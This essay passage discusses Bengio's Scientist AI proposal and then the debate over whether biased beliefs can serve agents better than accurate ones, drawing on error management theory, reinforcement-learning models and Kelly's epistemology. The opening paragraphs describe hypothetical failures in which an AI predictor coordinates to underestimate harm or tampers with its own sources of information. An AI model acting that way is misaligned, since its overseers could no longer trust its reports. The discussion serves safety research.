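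Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would reward that coordination. But they don't measure either number for a real system, and the result doesn't cover accidental errors or deliberate misuse. They specify what converting text into evidence must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

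In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter found the direction promising but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter also expected most of the safeguards to fail for systems with superhuman abilities. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related concern that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

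A predictor with limited computing power also has to choose which explanations to examine and which documents to look up, and these choices could let goals influence its beliefs again. Bengio and colleagues answer a similar objection, that a competitive system must gather information, run experiments and use tools. They would have the separate code make such choices. If a learned component chose which tools to use, it would be scored only on how much the tools improved the predictor's training objective, and the predictor would receive the results only as evidence. They leave the design of such a system to future work.

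Seeking information could itself give a system a reason to interfere with the world. The 2025 paper proposes choosing experiments by how much they are likely to reveal about competing theories, but warns that a system might then tamper with its sources of information. The paper proposes ruling out such tampering in the definition of the experiments and having a second copy of the predictor check them for danger.

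The reply is a good answer to the fear that a predictor will try to steer events, but it doesn't remove practical goals from the choice of what to compute. In the 2025 paper, a classifier has a preference if it gives one outcome twice the weight of another. Such a classifier would report 33% for an event with a 20% chance. Avoiding such weights doesn't settle which questions get the most computing power. In the paper's own example, quantum physics could in principle describe large molecules, but the calculations take too much computing power, so a limited predictor would rely on less general and less accurate chemical theories. How well those theories worked for a given question would depend partly on which subjects the predictor's designers had chosen to train it on.

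## Can a biased belief ever serve better than an accurate one?

A biased belief can serve an agent better than an accurate one if the agent can't adjust how it acts on its beliefs, or if the belief has effects of its own, such as comforting the agent or frightening a rival. Otherwise, an agent with accurate credences can do at least as well by changing its decision rule, which sets how confident it must be before it acts.

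### Seeing snakes

Error management theory holds that evolution gave people biases that protect them from harmful mistakes. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, compare these biases with the settings of a fire alarm. An alarm can miss a fire or go off when there isn't one. Designers make alarms very sensitive because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, even though this leads to more mistakes in total. If one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful in our evolutionary past, natural selection should have biased human judgement towards the less harmful kind.

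Suppose a walker sees something long and thin in the grass. Ignoring a snake would cost her 100 units, and jumping away from a stick would cost 1. If her credence in a snake is p, she expects to lose 100p by walking on and 1 − p by jumping. She should therefore jump when

100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101.

A person who jumps when her credence that something is a snake is 2% jumps away from a stick 98 times out of 100. Her credence is accurate, though someone watching might think that she sees snakes everywhere. Raising it to 50% wouldn't change what she does.

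McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that biased behaviour needs only a biased decision rule, which ordinary expected utility theory already recommends when one kind of error is worse than the other. They trace the confusion between biased behaviour and biased belief partly to *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), which defines adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. In one of that paper's examples, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and missing a snake is up to 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At the top of that range, an animal should treat an object as a snake even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to look that way. By Bayes' rule, an animal with perfectly accurate beliefs would at that point have only about 2% credence that the object was a snake, and would still treat it as one.

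Their standard for an unbiased judgement also requires too little evidence for a snake. Under this standard, the animal should believe in a snake whenever a snake is more likely than a stick to produce what it sees. That works only if snakes and sticks are equally common. If there are nine sticks to every snake, and a snake is twice as likely as a stick to produce what the animal sees, its credence in a snake should be only 18%.

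If the walker kept her probability threshold of 1/101 and also multiplied her odds of a snake by 100, she would count the harm of a miss twice, like the officials who relied on a cautious-sounding forecaster. She would jump whenever the actual odds were above 1 to 10,000.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's beliefs are biased. McKay and Efferson show that an agent may avoid the more harmful mistake because it thinks danger is more likely, because it thinks missing a real danger would do more harm, or because it is more confident that one mistake is worse than the other. Some cautious behaviour involves no belief at all. People often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, because a needless cough does much less harm than disease.

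### When the decision rule is fixed

The reply assumes that the agent can set its threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose instead that an animal's threshold for fleeing is fixed at a 50% credence that a snake is present. Evolution could still make it flee at the right moments by multiplying its odds by 100, which turns a credence of 2% into 67%. The animal would then behave exactly like the walker.

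The inflated credence works for one decision, but the same credence may guide others. If the animal also eats snakes, and a wasted hunt is as bad as a missed meal, it should hunt only when its accurate credence is above 50%. With the inflated credence, it will hunt objects that turn out to be sticks 98% of the time. A bias can compensate for one badly placed threshold, but it can't suit two decisions that need different thresholds.

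Defenders of error management therefore have to explain why the brain couldn't combine accurate beliefs with cautious rules. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) suggest that a biased belief may take fewer resources to produce, allow faster reactions or be easier to evolve from existing parts of the brain. A bias may also persist because every small step towards a better design would make the animal worse off. They add that animals often can't keep track of the probabilities and consequences they would need to know. These are plausible reasons why a bias could have evolved, but they aren't evidence that one did.

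McKay and Efferson accept that a constraint of this kind could make biased beliefs useful, and they think the theory needs such a constraint. They also see a difficulty for the many evolutionary psychologists who describe the mind as a set of specialised modules. If the modules work independently, evolution can improve one without harming the others, which removes one possible reason for a bias to evolve. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues likewise argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013) that biased beliefs can be optimal even though biased outcomes are not, and that a good theory may have to include the mechanisms that constrain behaviour.

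One of the better candidates for a real bias in perception comes from hearing. In John Neuhoff's experiments with moving loudspeakers, listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle explain this by saying it is better to prepare for an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and decide separately how early to move. A listener has a reason to prefer early estimates only if those estimates are bound to be wrong in one direction or the other.

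### When choices are noisy

In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners that had a sensible decision rule but carried it out unreliably. They found that confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already thinks, often increased the learners' rewards.

Their learners repeatedly chose between two options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with some probability. After every choice a learner saw what both options had paid, so the results don't depend on its giving up on an option after bad luck, as in the hot-stove effect. It then moved its estimate V of each option's value towards the payout R by

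α(R − V),

where α is the learning rate. A biased learner used a higher rate for good news about the option it had chosen and bad news about the one it had rejected. It used a lower rate for news that it had chosen badly.

The learners didn't always pick the option with the higher estimate. They chose option 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^((V₂ − V₁)/β)),

where a larger β makes choices more random. The table compares the best biased learner with one that simply averaged all the payouts it had seen, over 1,024 choices and many pairs of options. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows how often a learner with accurate estimates picks an option worth 0.3 more than the other.

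| Noise (β) | Picks the better option | Higher learning rate (the lower one is 0.05) | Reward compared with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 | about 0.2% less |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.15 | 1.6% more |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.30 | 4.6% more |
| 0.3 | 73% | 0.35 | 5.5% more |

The bias helps by widening the gap between the two estimates. In one simulation, the options paid out 65% and 35% of the time, and a moderately biased learner came to value the better one at about 0.8. If it valued the other at 0.2, then with β at 0.1, the gap of 0.6 would lead it to choose correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 95% for the true gap of 0.3.

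A learner with accurate estimates could get the same result by doubling the gap between them when it chooses, if the noise enters after the doubling. The bias would then belong in the decision rule again. But if the noise comes from reading the stored values, doubling the gap afterwards would double the noise too, and storing exaggerated values might be the only way to make the gap larger relative to the noise. The simulations don't distinguish these cases, because their formula adds noise to the choice without modeling its source.

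The exaggerated values would also mislead the learner in a different decision. If each try of the better option cost 0.7, the learner would pay because it expected 0.8, and would lose an average of 0.05 per try.

Too much bias can lock in the wrong choice. For a learner that always picks the option it values more, Lefebvre and colleagues calculated how much larger the higher learning rate can be than the lower one before this becomes possible. With payout probabilities of p for the better option and q for the worse one, the limit is

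√[(1/q − 1)/(1/p − 1)].

If the options pay out 60% and 40% of the time, the limit is 1.5. A learner whose higher learning rate is three times the lower one can settle on values of 0.67 for the worse option and 0.33 for the better one, even though it sees both payouts every time.

Other learners can help correct such errors. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated groups of up to 20 learners that watched each other's choices and rewards. A moderate bias helped in most conditions, and it helped larger groups more. But when both options were good, giving rewards 90% and 70% of the time, small groups did worse with the bias than without it. With a stronger bias, a group needed about four to six members before it benefited.

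### Beliefs that comfort

Some beliefs matter to people apart from their effect on decisions. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a theory on this idea in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). People enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so a little optimism makes them happier now but also leads to worse decisions. In their theory, the best belief balances this pleasure against the harm from those decisions.

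Suppose a woman has applied for a job and has a true chance p of getting it. Believing that her chance is x gives her pleasure worth a·x, and she faces many small decisions that depend on x, such as whether to look for a flat nearby. If the thresholds for those decisions are spread evenly, an earlier section showed that acting on x instead of p costs her (x − p)²/2 on average. Her total is

a·x − (x − p)²/2,

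which is highest at x = p + a. With p at 30% and a at 0.1, the best belief is 40%.

Some optimism always leaves her better off in this model, unless she is already certain of the job, because the pleasure grows steadily while the loss from a small error is tiny. Raising her credence from 30% to 31% adds 0.001 in pleasure and loses only 0.00005 through bad decisions. The same happened to the forecaster whose employer rewarded her for sounding cautious, except that here the reward comes from her own mind.

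She could keep the bias from harming her decisions by subtracting 10 points from her credence before each one, but she may no longer enjoy believing that her chance is 40% if she knows it is really 30%. Comfort is a better case for a biased belief than noise or a fixed threshold, because it seems to depend on her not also keeping an accurate estimate. Under the theory, one belief would serve her best, but she could hardly work out which one without first knowing her real chance, p.

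A belief has the most room for harmless error when few decisions depend on it. If only one does, her optimism does no harm as long as it keeps her belief on the correct side of that decision's threshold. But as with the factory's repair predictor, a new decision with a different threshold can make the same error harmful.

### Beliefs that others can read

A false belief can also help its holder by changing what other people do. Suppose two rivals want a piece of land worth 10 units, and a fight would do each of them 7 units of harm, whoever wins. One has a 40% chance of winning, so she would lose 3 on average by fighting and should give way. If she believes her chance is 80%, she expects to gain 1 and will fight. Her rival has a 60% chance, so he would lose 1 on average. If he can see that she is determined to fight, he gives way and she gets the land.

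Overconfidence helps her only if he can tell when she is bluffing and she has no other visible way to commit herself to fighting. Otherwise, accurate beliefs would serve her as well. He must also be more realistic than she is. If he too is convinced that he has an 80% chance of winning, they will fight, and both will lose on average.

Biologists have proposed several ways that biased beliefs could be an advantage. Johnson and colleagues cite a model in which overconfidence persists in a population because the prizes are large compared with the losses from conflict and nobody can judge opponents accurately. Marshall and colleagues think that such proposals, including the idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others, lack something crucial. Their distinction between beliefs and outcomes applies here, because an agent with accurate beliefs could also claim valuable prizes boldly when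 it is unsure of its rivals.

### Optimism as a bonus

Learners benefit from optimism about options they have hardly tried, because an option that looks bad after one attempt may be good. One way to create this optimism is to start every estimate very high and let experience lower it. The learner then tries everything, but its estimates for the options it has tried least are false.

A bonus on choices has the same benefit without the false estimates. Suppose a diner rates meals out of 10. She has eaten at her usual restaurant 100 times, with an average of 7, and at a new one twice, with an average of 6. She chooses the restaurant with the highest value of

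average + 10/√n,

where n is the number of meals she has had there. The usual restaurant scores 8 and the new one 13.1, so she goes to the new one, although she still expects the usual one to be better. If the new restaurant's average is still 6 after 25 meals, its score will have fallen to 8 as well, and she will have little reason to go on exploring.

If a friend asks which restaurant is better, she can give him her averages. Reinforcement learners often use a bonus like this, called an upper confidence bound. Unlike the optimism in control as inference, the bonus doesn't change the probability the learner gives to any outcome.

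### Evidence from people

Experiments on human bias often leave open whether the bias is in people's beliefs. Haselton and Buss tested two predictions on 217 students. They expected women to underestimate men's willingness to commit, because a woman abandoned with a child fared badly in our evolutionary past, and men to overestimate women's sexual interest, because missing an opportunity was worse for a man than being rejected.

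On a scale from 1 to 7, women rated men's reluctance to commit at 4.52 on average, and men rated it at 3.96. A second study, with 289 participants and questions that were less leading, found this difference again. Men saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39). But in the first study they saw more of it in men as well as in women, which a bias specific to women's intentions doesn't explain. There is also no accurate answer to compare the ratings with, so women may be too sceptical about men, or men may be too generous about one another.

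Paying people for accuracy should help only if an inaccurate belief loses them money. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people searched for fruit and other resources on a computer, predicted whether each attempt would be a hit or a miss, and earned the same amount for every correct prediction. Participants expected streaks and didn't learn to stop, although the sequence was as random as a series of coin tosses. This apparent false belief didn't reduce their expected earnings, because every way of guessing the result of a fair coin toss is right half the time. A participant who knew that the streaks were imaginary therefore had no reason to guess differently.

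Asking for probabilities and paying by the Brier score would separate the two explanations. Someone who said 70% after each hit would then have an expected penalty 0.04 higher than someone who said 50%.

People can expect a run of misses too, so expecting streaks isn't wishful thinking. Experiments on learning from rewards show something closer to it. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that people learned more from outcomes that favoured the choice they had just made. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated such an experiment using each participant's own level of noise, and found that most participants' learning rates were close to the ones that earned most. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* describes the same asymmetry in several species and links it to overestimating rewards and being overconfident in one's choices.

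The bias seems to depend on people making their own choices. Bergerot and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Valérian Chambon and colleagues in which the bias disappeared when participants had to copy a computer's choices and returned when they chose for themselves. A general preference for pleasant conclusions would presumably have affected both conditions. These results fit a system that reinforces its own successful actions, and the false expectations may be a side effect.

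It is also uncertain whether error management explains everyday optimism. The theory predicts overconfidence where success would bring large gains and failure only small losses. Jefferson argues that this prediction is hard to match with the existing data, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

### Evidence nobody wanted

If false beliefs are sometimes useful, is their usefulness ever a reason to hold them? Instrumentalists hold that believing rationally is a special case of taking the means to one's ends, where the end is having true beliefs. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, call this view attractive and quote W. V. Quine, who described the study of how we ought to form beliefs as "the technology of truth-seeking".

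Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that epistemic rationality can't be a form of instrumental rationality, because what we have reason to believe doesn't depend on our goals in the right way. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of course notes on his argument, gives his definitions of both terms. Epistemic rationality means believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable, while instrumental rationality means taking the means to one's ends.

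Suppose a woman is about to watch a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. A stranger in the queue tells her that the detective did it. Believing this serves none of her goals, and it spoils her evening. Yet if the stranger is reliable, she now has a strong reason to believe it. Ordinary instrumental reasons depend on a person's goals, so someone who no longer wants to go to Paris no longer has a reason to buy the ticket.

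An instrumentalist can answer that the filmgoer has a standing goal of believing the truth, which the spoiler serves even if she dislikes it. But people don't seem to want the truth about everything, and she particularly didn't want this one. Other instrumentalists appeal to the habit of following evidence instead of to the single belief. The habit serves almost all her goals, even if it occasionally ruins a film. Kelly's defender can ask why she should keep to it when it doesn't help.

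The instrumentalist's best answer is probably that she couldn't make exceptions safely. To ignore selected evidence, she would need a way to overrule inconvenient beliefs, and she would be tempted to use it elsewhere. Designers have the same reason to protect a predictor from a policy's influence. This justifies the habit of following the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the stranger's remark is evidence for the ending. The remark would be evidence even if she could ignore it safely.

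Another reply is that the missing goal belongs to the believer's community. Other people rely on what she tells them, so their shared aims may give her reasons that her own wishes don't. This explains why we criticise people for ignoring evidence. It is less convincing for someone stranded alone on an island, who still seems to have reason to believe the tide is rising when she sees the water come up the beach.

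Practical reasons clearly bear on inquiry. Before the stranger speaks, the woman has a good reason to cover her ears, and a detective has a good reason to question one suspect first. Whether practical reasons bear on belief itself is more controversial. If someone offers the woman €1,000 to believe it will rain tomorrow, she has a reason to want that belief, and perhaps to see a hypnotist, but the money doesn't make rain more likely. Philosophers who think only evidence can be a reason for belief say the offer gives her only a reason to act. Pragmatists answer that if a belief would do her enough good, that counts in favour of holding it.

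The dispute between pragmatists and Kelly matters most when holding a belief helps make it true. Suppose a patient who gives herself a probability x of recovering has an actual chance of 0.4 + 0.3x, because hope keeps her exercising. Her estimate matches her actual chance only if it is about 57%. If she were certain of recovery, her chance would be 70%. A pragmatist may say that she ought to be certain, while Kelly can agree that certainty would be good for her and still deny that her evidence supports it. Whichever of them is right about the word "ought", her doctor can encourage her to exercise, which may give her the benefit directly, and he should use the accurate probability when he plans her care.
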